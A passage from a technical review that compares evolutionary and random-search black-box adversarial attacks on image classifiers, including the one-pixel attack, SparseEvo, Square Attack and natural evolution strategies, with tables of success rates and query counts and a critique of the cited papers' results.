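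The researchers also used the original test set to check how they counted untargeted success. A single attack with an untargeted fitness function succeeded about as often as trying all nine targets (35.2% against 32.0% on Network in Network, for example). An attacker who will accept any error therefore gains little from running nine searches.

Changing one pixel is a small perturbation only in L0. On the all-convolutional network, the average change was 123 brightness levels per colour, or about 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is nearly ten times the L∞ limit of 0.05 used in most of the CIFAR-10 tests of score-based attacks. Letting the attack change three pixels on that network doubled targeted success to 40.6% and raised untargeted success to 86.5%.

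For ImageNet, Su and colleagues resized 150 images to 227 × 227 pixels, and the attack succeeded on about 24 of them (16%). The search space was 50 times larger than CIFAR-10's, but they kept the same number of evaluations to save time. A full run of 40,000 queries can test each CIFAR-10 pixel 39 times, with different colours, but is too short to test every pixel of the larger image even once. One pixel also makes up 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and only 0.002% of the ImageNet one, so many images may have no one-pixel adversarial example. A longer search would help only where such an example exists, and the experiment didn't show how many failures were due to the short search.

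Changing more pixels also makes the search harder. Ghosh and colleagues extended the five-number encoding to any number of pixels, so changing all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image requires 250,880 numbers. They argue that standard differential evolution performs poorly with so many dimensions. Their attack, DEceit, switches between the usual formula for generating candidates and one that starts from the best candidate.

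It is unclear how much differential evolution contributed to the one-pixel results. Su and colleagues compared it with random search, which changed a random pixel to a random colour on each try.

| Network, Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Differential evolution | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% |
| VGG-16 | 63.5% | 15.6% |

The paper describes 100 random search trials per image, but also says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If random search had 80,000, differential evolution was clearly better, especially on VGG-16. If it had only 100, random search fooled the all-convolutional network on half the images with a tiny fraction of the queries, and its lower success rate could be entirely due to the shorter search.

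*SparseFool* (2018) reports that its white-box attack found sparse perturbations 270 times faster than the one-pixel attack, with about a hundredth of the queries, although it changed more pixels on CIFAR-10. The paper left the one-pixel attack out of its ImageNet tests because that attack took too much computation.

### Other evolutionary algorithms for one pixel

*A Comparative Analysis of Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks* (Clare, Marques and Correia, 2024) compares differential evolution with a genetic algorithm and covariance matrix adaptation on CIFAR-10. It measures the success rate, the number of evaluations, the distortion, how many different adversarial examples each algorithm found per image and how much of the search space it covered. The last two matter because an image may have several vulnerable pixels, and an algorithm that converges early may find only one. The abstract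 doesn't say which algorithm performed best, only that the tests showed each one's potential.

Covariance matrix adaptation suits this task unusually well because the matrix describing how the five numbers should change together is only 5 × 5. The algorithm can therefore run in full, without the simplification that Dong and colleagues needed for face images.

Success rates from separate papers aren't enough to determine which algorithm is best. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists 42% to 71% for differential evolution, about 40% for genetic algorithms and 24% to 82.8% for covariance matrix adaptation. These ranges pool results from different datasets and networks. The range for differential evolution is labelled as covering both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the 16% that Su and colleagues reported for ImageNet falls outside it.

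### SparseEvo: evolving a mask with labels alone

*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, an attack on classifiers that return only a label. In a targeted attack, SparseEvo starts with an image that the classifier assigns to the target class. Each candidate is a mask with one bit per pixel, where 1 takes the pixel from this starting image and 0 keeps the pixel from the original image.

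SparseEvo takes the colour of each changed pixel from the starting image, so it doesn't search over colours. This makes the search space much smaller, but the attack can't find an adversarial example that needs a changed pixel to have a different colour from the one at the same position in the starting image.

The fitness of a mask, which the attack minimises, is

- the L2 distance between the mixed image and the original, if the classifier gives the target class (or, in an untargeted attack, any wrong class);
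- infinity otherwise.

The attack needs one query to get the label, and it can calculate the distance without the classifier. Vo and colleagues use L2 instead of counting changed pixels (L0) because minimising L0 directly is NP-hard, and they found that L2 was a better substitute than the sum of absolute changes. Restoring a pixel always lowers both L2 and L0, but the two measures can rank masks differently when the masks change different pixels.

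In this example, the images are greyscale and have six pixels. The starting image differs from the original by 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and we assume the classifier gives the target class for every mask below.

| Mask | Pixels changed | Fitness (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 4 | 0.883 |
| B: 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 0.806 |
| C: 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 5 | 0.812 |
| Child: 1 0 1 0 0 1 | 3 | 0.837 |

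C changes one more pixel than A but has better fitness, because it leaves out the third pixel, where the two images differ a lot.

To build the first population, SparseEvo starts from a mask with a 1 wherever the two images differ and sets a fixed number of randomly chosen 1s to 0. If the resulting image is still misclassified as required, the new mask joins the population. SparseEvo repeats this with new random choices until the population is full.

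Each later round creates one child by recombining the best mask with two others drawn at random, a step Vo and colleagues call binary differential recombination. Bits can't differ by a scaled amount as colours can, so the difference between two masks is the set of pixels on which they disagree. Mutation then sets a fixed share of the child's ones, chosen at random, to zero. This restores those pixels to their original colours, and only recombination can change them again.

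Suppose recombination in the example gives 1 0 1 1 0 1 and mutation switches off the fourth pixel, producing the child in the table. The child's fitness of 0.837 is better than that of A, the worst mask in the population, so it replaces A. If the classifier had returned any class other than the target, the child's fitness would have been infinite and the attack would have discarded it. Each round takes one query, compared with six for a GenAttack generation.

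Population-based search therefore does not require scores. GenAttack, AdversarialPSO and ABCAttack need them because their candidates start out correctly classified. SparseEvo's candidates are all adversarial from the start, so it can rank them by their distance from the original image.

Ghosh and colleagues had used a different way to rank candidates by labels in their attack, DEceit. It mainly searches for one universal perturbation that works on many images, and it scores each candidate by how many images change label. This score is graded even though the classifier returns only labels, but each candidate requires a query for every image. By changing 5,000 of 50,176 pixels by at most 10 brightness levels, DEceit altered the label of 66% of images on VGG-16 and 60% on GoogleNet.

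A later attack, DevoPatch, applies differential evolution to patches and also needs only labels. According to *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023), DevoPatch searches over whole numbers because SparseEvo's masks can't define the contiguous region a patch requires.

### SparseEvo against newer sparse attacks

Vo and colleagues show a targeted attack that used at most 10,000 queries and changed 78 of an image's 50,176 pixels, making the classifier label a traffic light as a street sign. They report that SparseEvo needed far fewer queries than Pointwise, an earlier label-only attack that greedily restores pixels to their original values. With a limited query budget, SparseEvo's success rate was also comparable to that of PGD₀, a white-box attack.

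In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared SparseEvo and Pointwise with their own attack, RLGPA, which also starts from a misclassified image and restores parts of the original. RLGPA keeps a single candidate, tests one group of colour values at a time and undoes any restoration that makes the image lose its wrong label. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attacks, sets the size of the groups and their testing order.

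The table shows the median share of the input that remained changed, followed by the success rate. An attack succeeded if it changed at most 5% of a CIFAR-10 image or 1% of an ImageNet image. The CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-18 and 100 images per type of attack, and the ImageNet tests used ResNet-50 and 200 images per type.

| Attack and queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 200 | 0.59%; 91% | 2.15%; 85% | 0.33%; 93% |
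| CIFAR-10, untargeted, 500 | 0.59%; 96% | 2.15%; 86% | 0.26%; 100% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 1,000 | 42.24%; 0% | 2.10%; 90% | 8.69%; 24% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted, 2,000 | 22.36%; 11% | 1.81%; 95% | 0.85%; 99% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 2,000 | 0.24%; 68% | 0.26%; 87% | 0.04%; 96% |
| ImageNet, untargeted, 5,000 | 0.16%; 80% | 0.23%; 87.5% | 0.04%; 99.5% |
| ImageNet, targeted, 10,000 | 74.64%; 0% | 2.75%; 20% | 1.16%; 45.5% |
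| ImageNet, targeted, 20,000 | 65.64%; 0% | 0.70%; 71.5% | 0.34%; 88.5% |

SparseEvo did far better than Pointwise in targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, Pointwise, a greedy method, did better, and the median number of pixels SparseEvo changed stayed at about 22 between 200 and 500 queries.

RLGPA had the highest success rate in every row except targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 1,000 queries, where SparseEvo succeeded almost four times as often. RLGPA starts slowly partly because each query can restore at most about 0.4% of the values that are still changed. Its standard group size is half that, so 1,000 queries would leave about 13% of the values changed even if every restoration passed.

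With 2,000 queries, SparseEvo also did better than RLGPA in untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, keeping the change within 0.5% of the image 74% of the time, compared with 51.5% for RLGPA. With 5,000 queries, RLGPA led by 98% to 93%. With 20,000 queries, its lead was much larger in targeted attacks on the same network, at 73% to 15.5%.

These shares aren't measured in the same way for both attacks, though. SparseEvo changes whole pixels, whereas RLGPA can restore one colour value of a pixel and leave the other two changed. In targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 2,000 queries, RLGPA's median of 0.85% is 26 of the image's 3,072 values. Those could lie in 9 to 26 pixels, while SparseEvo's median was 18 or 19 pixels. On ImageNet with 20,000 queries, RLGPA changed about 510 values, in 170 to 510 pixels, and SparseEvo changed about 350 pixels. RLGPA's lead in targeted attacks might therefore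 shrink or disappear if L0 were measured in pixels. RLGPA would still lead in untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 500 queries, for example, it changed 8 values, in at most 8 pixels, while SparseEvo changed 22 pixels.

RLGPA performed nearly as well without its neural network in a separate targeted test on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The full attack kept the change within 1% of the values on 59% of images. The version without the network always started with the values it had most often restored successfully on that image. It reached 57%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Choosing at random among RLGPA's restoration methods gave 46%. In the main comparison, SparseEvo reached 25% at the same limit, again counted in whole pixels. A single candidate with a good restoration rule can therefore compete with an evolving population, even without reinforcement learning.

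Evolutionary search is also no longer central among score-based sparse attacks. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists evolutionary methods such as the one-pixel attack first in its history, followed by reinforcement learning, pixel rearrangement and Bayesian search. *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search, and its published abstract claims that the untargeted version outperforms all black-box and even white-box L0 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the current standard for testing networks against sparse attacks is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two white-box attacks with Sparse-RS and contains no population-based attack.

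## Whether a population is needed: random search and a 2026 test of seven optimisers

Random search also works well when every pixel may change. Square Attack, which uses no crossover or velocities, maintains one altered image. It changes a random square patch and keeps the change only if the classifier's scores move toward the desired misclassification. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it mainly for the score-based, fixed-ball problem that GenAttack and ABCAttack also address, so comparing it with them directly tests what a population adds.

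### One image and a square patch

The attack starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide. In every stripe, each of the three colours moves by the full limit ε, up or down at random. The attack then tries to lower the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score until it falls below zero. Each iteration takes one query and has four steps:

- Take the side length of the square from a fixed schedule.
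- Choose a random position for the square.
- For each colour, add either 2ε or −2ε to every value in the square, and clip the results to the limit.
- Submit the new image, and keep it only if the margin is lower than before.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the square covers four values whose current changes are 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. If the attack draws −0.10, adding it gives −0.05, −0.15, −0.05 and −0.05, and clipping makes all four −0.05. Every value therefore stays at one extreme of the permitted range, unless the pixel was already close to black or white.

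With a budget of 10,000 queries, the first squares cover 5% of the image, and this share halves eight times. The side lengths below are for a 299 × 299 image.

| Iterations | Share of the image | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 5% | 67 |
| To 50 | 2.5% | 47 |
| To 200 | 1.25% | 33 |
| To 1,000 | 0.63% | 24 |
| To 2,000 | 0.31% | 17 |
| To 4,000 | 0.16% | 12 |
| To 6,000 | 0.08% | 8 |
| To 8,000 | 0.04% | 6 |
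| To 10,000 | 0.02% | 4 |

The squares shrink quickly at first, to an eighth of their original area after 200 iterations. ABCAttack's onlookers, by contrast, still change almost as many values after 330 queries as at the start.

### Square Attack and ABCAttack on Inception-v3

Both attacks have untargeted results on Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The last row counts each failure as using the full budget.

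| | Square Attack | ABCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.7% | 90.0% |
| Mean queries, successes | 197 | 2,759 |
| Query budget | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Mean queries, all attacks | 226 | 5,483 |

The two tests used different images and possibly different copies of the network. Andriushchenko and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked those that the network classified correctly, while the ABCAttack test used 500 correctly classified ones. ABCAttack was allowed three times as many queries, which favours its success rate. The choice of images can't explain the 24-fold difference in the last row, but that difference doesn't isolate the effect of keeping a population, because ABCAttack also starts well inside the permitted range and adds noise without any spatial pattern.

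Square Attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 73 queries on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. Ten runs on ResNet-50 with different random seeds had no failures, and their mean query counts varied by only about two queries around 72.

A limit of 0.05 produces visible changes. With a limit of 4 brightness levels out of 255, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as imperceptible, the success rate on Inception-v3 dropped to 94.6% and the mean number of queries rose to 1,013.

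For targeted attacks, they replaced the margin with the log-probability of the target class. They suspected that the margin worked badly because the strongest competing class kept changing, so successive patches undid each other's effects. With the new objective, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 Inception-v3 images with a median of 2,859 queries. GenAttack's median at the same limit was 11,081 queries on a different set of 100 images.

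Square Attack is weaker in L2. An L2 limit applies to the total change across the image, so the L2 version has to remove the change from one window to enlarge it in another. In targeted L2 attacks on Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of images, while Bandits, which estimates gradients, failed on 24.5%.

A single-candidate search can also get past gradient masking, an ability that the GenAttack paper partly credited to its attack's population. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks. With an L2 limit of 2.5, a white-box gradient attack with 100 random restarts left 36.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack.

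### How much the squares contribute

Andriushchenko and colleagues also varied the patches and the starting pattern while keeping one candidate and the same acceptance rule. These tests used ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, and every version succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed together | Direction of change | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
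| Scattered | Same within each colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Same within each colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same within each colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Better-structured changes therefore made the attack 5.5 times as efficient without adding any candidates. Even the version with scattered pixels needed fewer queries than ABCAttack, which averaged between 568 and 1,839 on the three other networks it attacked at this image size. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it gives no sign that ABCAttack's population made up for its unstructured noise.

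The squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters over the image and computes a weighted sum in each window. A patch has its largest effect on a filter when it covers the whole window. If an attacker can change 36 pixels and the filters are 3 × 3, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 complete windows, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10. Scattered pixels usually cover no complete window.

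Moving all the values of one colour in the same direction helps because neighbouring values often have similar slopes. If all 100 values in a 10 × 10 patch have the same slope, moving them together changes the score by 100 times the effect of moving one. If each value moves in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel, and the change averages about 8 times the effect of moving one.

### Natural evolution strategies

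Some attacks use a population without keeping any of its members. A natural evolution strategy, for example, samples points around the current image and uses their scores only to estimate which way to move. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, credit Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues with bringing the method to black-box attacks in 2018. The method was one of the gradient estimators in the GenAttack paper's comparison.

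Let F be the score the attacker wants to raise and x the current image. The method replaces F(x) with the average of F over a bell curve centred on x, with standard deviation σ. The gradient of this average equals the expected value of F(x + σu)u/σ, where u is a vector of independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. An attacker can estimate that expectation from scores alone. A common version submits opposite points in pairs:

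g = 1/(2nσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

An estimate from n random directions takes 2n queries. Pairing removes the part of F that is the same on both sides, which would otherwise add noise. The attack then moves x along g, clips the result to the permitted range and draws new directions.

Suppose F rises by 3 for each unit of the first input value and by 1 for each unit of the second. The directions (0.8, −0.6) and (0.5, 1.1) give slopes of 1.8 and 2.6. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives g = (1.37, 0.89), about 15° from the true direction, (3, 1). This estimate takes four queries. In an image with thousands of values, a few dozen directions give a much rougher estimate.

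In general, a natural evolution strategy adjusts the distribution from which it draws its points, including the distribution's width and shape. It is called "natural" because it measures each step by how much the distribution changes. If the distribution is a round bell curve of fixed width, measuring steps this way changes only the length of g.

The attack does not select survivors from the sampled points or combine them by crossover. A larger population makes the estimated direction more accurate, but the attack still keeps only one image. HopSkipJump's estimate has the same form but uses labels instead of scores.

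### The same tiles with and without a population

Meunier and colleagues compared several optimisers on the same structured search space. They divided the image into square tiles and applied one change per colour to each tile. Like GenAttack's coarse grid, this reduces the number of values to search. With 50 tiles on each side, the search has 7,500 values instead of Inception-v3's 268,203. (The paper gives only the number of tiles, but its CIFAR-10 settings go up to 32, the width of the image, so the number presumably refers to one side.)

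Each value τ can be any number, and the change to the tile is ε tanh(τ), which always stays within the limit. Changes near the limit require large values of τ, so optimisers that can take long steps have an advantage.

The simplest evolution strategy, written (1+1), has one parent and one child at a time, like the face-recognition attack by Dong and colleagues. Each child is the parent plus random noise, which doubles in strength after a success and weakens by 16% after a failure, so its strength is stable when one child in five succeeds. Meunier and colleagues tried bell-curve noise and Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces very long steps.

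Covariance matrix adaptation draws a population of candidates from a bell curve and ranks them by fitness. It then moves the centre of the curve to a weighted average of the best candidates and stretches the curve along directions that recently improved fitness. The comparison includes the full version and a diagonal version, which learns only a variance for each value, as Dong and colleagues' attack does.

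The table gives results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 50 tiles per side, a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The last column gives the number of attacks that still failed after all 10,000 queries.

| Optimiser | Candidates | Success | Mean queries, successes | Mean queries, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | None kept | 38.2% | 527 | 6,381 |
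| Differential evolution | Population | 76.0% | 699 | 2,931 |
| (1+1), bell-curve noise | One | 92.8% | 661 | 1,333 |
| (1+1), Cauchy noise | One | 97.3% | 510 | 766 |
| Covariance adaptation, diagonal | Population | 98.7% | 623 | 745 |
| Covariance adaptation, full | Population | 99.2% | 630 | 705 |

Random draws of tiled noise, without any search, fooled the network on 38.2% of images, and half of those successes took at most five queries. Differential evolution, which keeps a population, did much worse than either one-candidate strategy. The best population method used only 8% fewer queries than the best one-candidate method.

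Even that small lead depends on the fitness function. The table's results use the log-probability of the true class. Meunier and colleagues repeated the test using the difference between the true class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes. With failed attacks counted as using the full query budget, the single-candidate Cauchy strategy then averaged 463 queries, fewer than the 548 for full covariance adaptation. For comparison, better patches cut Square Attack's mean from 401 queries to 73 on ResNet-50.

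In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, however, covariance adaptation clearly outperformed the (1+1) strategy. The full version succeeded on every image with a mean of 6,662 queries, while the Cauchy strategy succeeded on 83.2% with a mean of 9,789. Covariance adaptation also led on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by 40.2% to 31.7% with 32 tiles per side. These leads may not come from the population, because covariance adaptation also learns a separate step size for each value and, in the full version, which values should move together.

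Other attacks match these results without a population. Parsimonious, which shifts each block of pixels up or down by the maximum allowed amount, also succeeded in every targeted attack, with a mean of 7,184 queries. Its success rate on the adversarially trained network was 42%. The Square Attack paper reports a mean of 4,584 queries for the same targeted task.

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) uses a single candidate, a set of overlapping, partly transparent shapes, and the same fitness function as GenAttack. A circle takes seven numbers (two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency), so 100 circles take 700 numbers, compared with 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each child changes one shape, and the better of parent and child survives. The chance of redrawing a shape's numbers from scratch grows with each consecutive failure and reaches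 75% after ten, which can help a single candidate escape a poor region. Williams and Li report higher targeted success on three CIFAR-10 networks than earlier black-box attacks, including GenAttack.

### QuEry Attack: Square Attack's patches in a population

The most direct way to test whether a population helps is to add one to Square Attack. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, came close to this with QuEry Attack. It starts with 70 striped copies of the image and uses Square Attack's patches as mutations. It chooses each parent by drawing 25 candidates at random and taking the best. Crossover swaps a run of pixels between two parents. The best candidate always survives, and the fitness includes a penalty for the L2 size of the perturbation.

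Lapid and colleagues compared the two attacks on 200 images per dataset, with up to 84,000 queries on ImageNet and 42,000 on CIFAR-10. These results are for their tightest limit, 6 brightness levels out of 255.

| Dataset and network | QuEry: success | QuEry: median queries | Square: success | Square: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
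| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

On ImageNet, the success rates differ by at most two images out of 200, and the median query counts are within 15% of each other. A typical QuEry Attack run also involved little evolution, since with 70 candidates per generation, 276 queries amount to about four generations and 77 to just over one.

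At the looser limits of 12, 18 and 24 levels, QuEry Attack's median query counts on ImageNet were between 1 and 22. Most of those attacks must have ended before all 70 initial candidates had been tested, and before any selection or crossover, so these results compare two ways of choosing a starting pattern.

The Square Attack results on CIFAR-10 look faulty, which makes QuEry Attack's larger advantage there doubtful. On the CIFAR-10 version of Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate was 89.5% with a limit of 24 levels and 95.5% with a limit of 6. A looser limit permits every perturbation that a tighter one does, so a working attack should succeed at least as often. The same reversal appears on MNIST, where Square Attack succeeded on 86.0% of images at 80 levels and 93.0% at 60. On the ImageNet version of Inception-v3, it reached 95.5% at 12 levels, compared with 99.7% in its designers'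 tests, which used almost the same limit and far fewer queries. The most likely explanation is a problem with the code or settings.

Lapid and colleagues conclude that QuEry Attack is superior, but their ImageNet results are about as consistent with equal performance. They also did not run their own code with a single candidate, which would have isolated the effect of the population. They note that a population is easy to evaluate in parallel, so an attack may finish sooner even if it uses just as many queries.

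### Seven optimisers with a population of 500

In August 2026, Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven optimisers in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They mainly wanted to find better test problems for optimisers. Standard test suites rely on a few formulas, some from the 1970s, and their problems usually have at most 1,000 variables, whereas an attack on a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528.

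The seven methods were a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, three self-adjusting versions of differential evolution (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimiser and INFO. The grey wolf optimiser moves candidates towards the three best, and INFO moves them using weighted averages. Each of the seven methods kept 500 candidates for up to 500 iterations, which allows about 250,000 queries per attack. All of them used a software library's default settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how well those defaults suit the task.

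The attacks were untargeted. The optimisers maximised

−log p − α‖δ‖₂²,

where p is the true class's probability, δ is the perturbation and α is the weight of the penalty on its size. No value could change by more than ε. (The reported objective values fit a penalty on the plain L2 size better than one on its square.) The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Optimiser | ε = 0.1, no penalty | ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, no penalty | ε = 0.2, α = 0.1 |
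|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.68% | 61.04% | 57.14% | 97.40% |
| SHADE | 25.97% | 40.26% | 55.84% | 89.61% |
| JADE | 27.27% | 50.65% | 54.55% | 81.82% |
| Differential evolution | 28.57% | 59.74% | 59.74% | 74.03% |
| SADE | 28.57% | 37.66% | 55.84% | 66.23% |
| Grey wolf | 1.30% | 32.47% | 10.39% | 62.34% |
| INFO | 25.97% | 25.97% | 53.25% | 53.25% |

The best results required very large changes. An ε of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels, four times the limit in most of the CIFAR-10 tests of GenAttack and ABCAttack. At ε = 0.01 and the same penalty, no optimiser succeeded on more than 4% of images. On ImageNet, with the same penalty, success ranged from 85% to 100% at ε = 0.2, and every attack failed at ε = 0.01.

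The samples also appear to be small. All the CIFAR-10 percentages fit a sample of 77 images (97.40% is 75 images and 74.03% is 57), and the ImageNet percentages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 images. Zarzecki and Arabas describe 100 runs per image, but the percentages appear to count only one result per image, because 7,700 runs would produce many percentages that 77 results cannot. If these inferences are right, the genetic algorithm's lead over SHADE at ε = 0.2 is six images, and a five-point difference on ImageNet is one image.

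### What random noise achieves

With the penalty, the genetic algorithm's success rate at ε = 0.2 rises from 57.14% to 97.40%, but the column for the first success suggests an explanation other than a large benefit from the penalty. Zarzecki and Arabas describe the column as a count of queries, but without the penalty it is 1.0 for every CIFAR-10 setting with any success, with no variation between images. Attacks would not all succeed on their first query, even by luck, so the column probably counts iterations of 500 candidates. If so, the successes without a penalty came from the initial random noise or from one round of recombining it.

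The runs without a penalty may even have stopped after one iteration. At ε = 0.2, the genetic algorithm's mean objective was 1.69 without the penalty and 2.63 with it, even after subtracting the penalty. A search that maximises −log p alone should raise that term at least as far as one that must also keep the perturbation small.

The grey wolf results support the same inference. In the standard algorithm, the random part of each move shrinks to zero by the last permitted iteration, when each candidate moves to the average of the three best. If only one iteration was permitted, that would be the average of three patterns of starting noise. Noise spread evenly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, and averaging three such patterns reduces it to ε/3, which is 0.033 at ε = 0.1 and 0.067 at ε = 0.2. The reported sizes without a penalty are close to these, at 0.0335 and 0.0658.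 With the penalty on (α = 0.1), the size at ε = 0.2 is 0.1468, which does not match.

If so, the columns without a penalty are an accidental random-noise baseline. On CIFAR-10, noise fooled the network on about a quarter of images at ε = 0.1 and more than half at ε = 0.2. On ImageNet, it fooled the network on 50% to 60% of images at ε = 0.1 and 85% to 100% at ε = 0.2, excluding the grey wolf optimiser, whose averaging weakens the noise. INFO's CIFAR-10 success rates are the same with and without the penalty, so INFO may have added nothing to the noise in either column.

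At ε = 0.2, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 75 of the 77 images, compared with 44 for its starting noise. It took a mean of 4.2 iterations, or roughly 2,100 queries, to reach the first success. Its perturbations stayed about the size of the noise, at 0.1115 compared with an expected 0.1155. They were among the smallest in the test mainly because other methods, such as differential evolution, pushed values towards the limit.

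The comparison shows that evolution can improve on random noise. It cannot show that this requires 500 candidates, or even more than one, because all seven methods use populations and the comparison includes neither Square Attack nor a (1+1) strategy.

### Are there many local optima?

The usual argument for a population is that a lone candidate may get stuck at a local optimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. To show that attacks have many such points, Zarzecki and Arabas built a local search and ran it repeatedly on the same images with different random numbers. The search starts from the original image and raises randomly chosen values, keeping each change that doesn't lower the objective, until the classifier misclassifies the image. It then reduces the changed values one at a time, each as far as it can while the image stays misclassified.

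Different runs changed different pixels and ended with different objective values. The researchers conclude that the problem has many local optima. But their search can end at many different points even if there is only one optimum, because it stops raising values at the first error and then reduces them one at a time.

Suppose an image has two values and the classifier errs whenever the changes to them, a and b, add up to at least 1. The smallest perturbation in L2 that causes an error is (0.5, 0.5), and there are no other local minima. A run that first crosses the boundary at (0.8, 0.3) reduces a to 0.7 and stops at (0.7, 0.3), because reducing either change alone would restore the correct label. Another run might stop at (0.1, 0.9). Both runs could still find a smaller perturbation by reducing the larger change and increasing the smaller one at the same time.

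Many local optima are still likely in a problem this large. The ten Boundary Attack runs that ended at two clearly different distances are better evidence, because each run kept refining the whole image. But those runs searched for the nearest misclassified image, whereas the fixed-ball problem accepts any misclassified image within the limit, so many of its optima may be acceptable answers. A local optimum traps a single candidate only if the classifier is still correct there. Square Attack had no failures in ten runs on ResNet-50, which suggests that such traps are rare on undefended networks at a limit of 0.05.

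Traps may matter more on networks trained to resist attacks. Against two such MNIST networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image and counted any success. On one, this left 88.25% of images correctly classified, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack. On the other, it left 92.58%, fewer than the 93.33% left by the best white-box attack. Restarts explore different regions as a population does, but they share no information. With 20,000 queries per run, they can also take up to a million queries on an image on which every run fails. None of these papers compares restarts with a population at the same total number of queries, so it remains unknown whether sharing information between candidates would help on such networks.

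## Success, queries and perturbation size compared

The attacks in this report differ in which classifier outputs they receive and in when they stop. The first table lists CIFAR-10 results, all from untargeted attacks except GenAttack's.

| Attack | Information | Stops at | Success | Queries | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack (targeted) | Scores | First success | 96.5% | 804 (median) | L∞ up to 0.05 |
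| ABCAttack | Scores | First success | 98.6% | 330 (mean) | L2 1.64 |
| AdversarialPSO | Scores | End of shrinking stage | 99.6% | 1,224 (mean) | L2 1.41 |
| POBA-GA | Scores | Fitness threshold or 100 rounds | 100% | 381 (mean) | L2 about 0.46 |
| One-pixel attack | Scores | Score threshold or 100 rounds | 68.7% | 16,000 (mean) | One pixel |
| SparseEvo | Label | Query budget | 86% | 500 | 2.15% of pixels |
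| HopSkipJump | Label | Query budget | – | 1,000 | L2 0.56 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Convergence | – | Not reported | L2 0.13 |

A dash marks a boundary method tested without a maximum distance, so its success rate is uninformative. SparseEvo's 86% is the share of images it attacked successfully by changing at most 5% of their pixels.

The second table covers ImageNet, again with GenAttack as the only targeted attack.

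| Attack and network | Information | Success | Queries | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack, Inception-v3 | Scores | 100% | 11,081 (median) | L∞ up to 0.05 |
| ABCAttack, Inception-v3 | Scores | 90.0% | 2,759 (mean) | L∞ up to 0.05 |
| AdversarialPSO, Inception-v3 | Scores | 82.0% | 2,833 (mean) | L2 3.83 |
| POBA-GA, VGG-19 | Scores | 96% | 3,786 (mean) | L2 about 1.5 |
| Triangle Attack, ResNet-18 | Label | 94.0% | 1,000 (budget) | L2 up to 19.4 |
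| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50 | Label | – | 1,000 (budget) | L2 9.75 |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50 | Label | – | 20,000 (budget) | L2 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, ResNet-50 | Label | – | 1.2 million (mean) | L2 0.12 |

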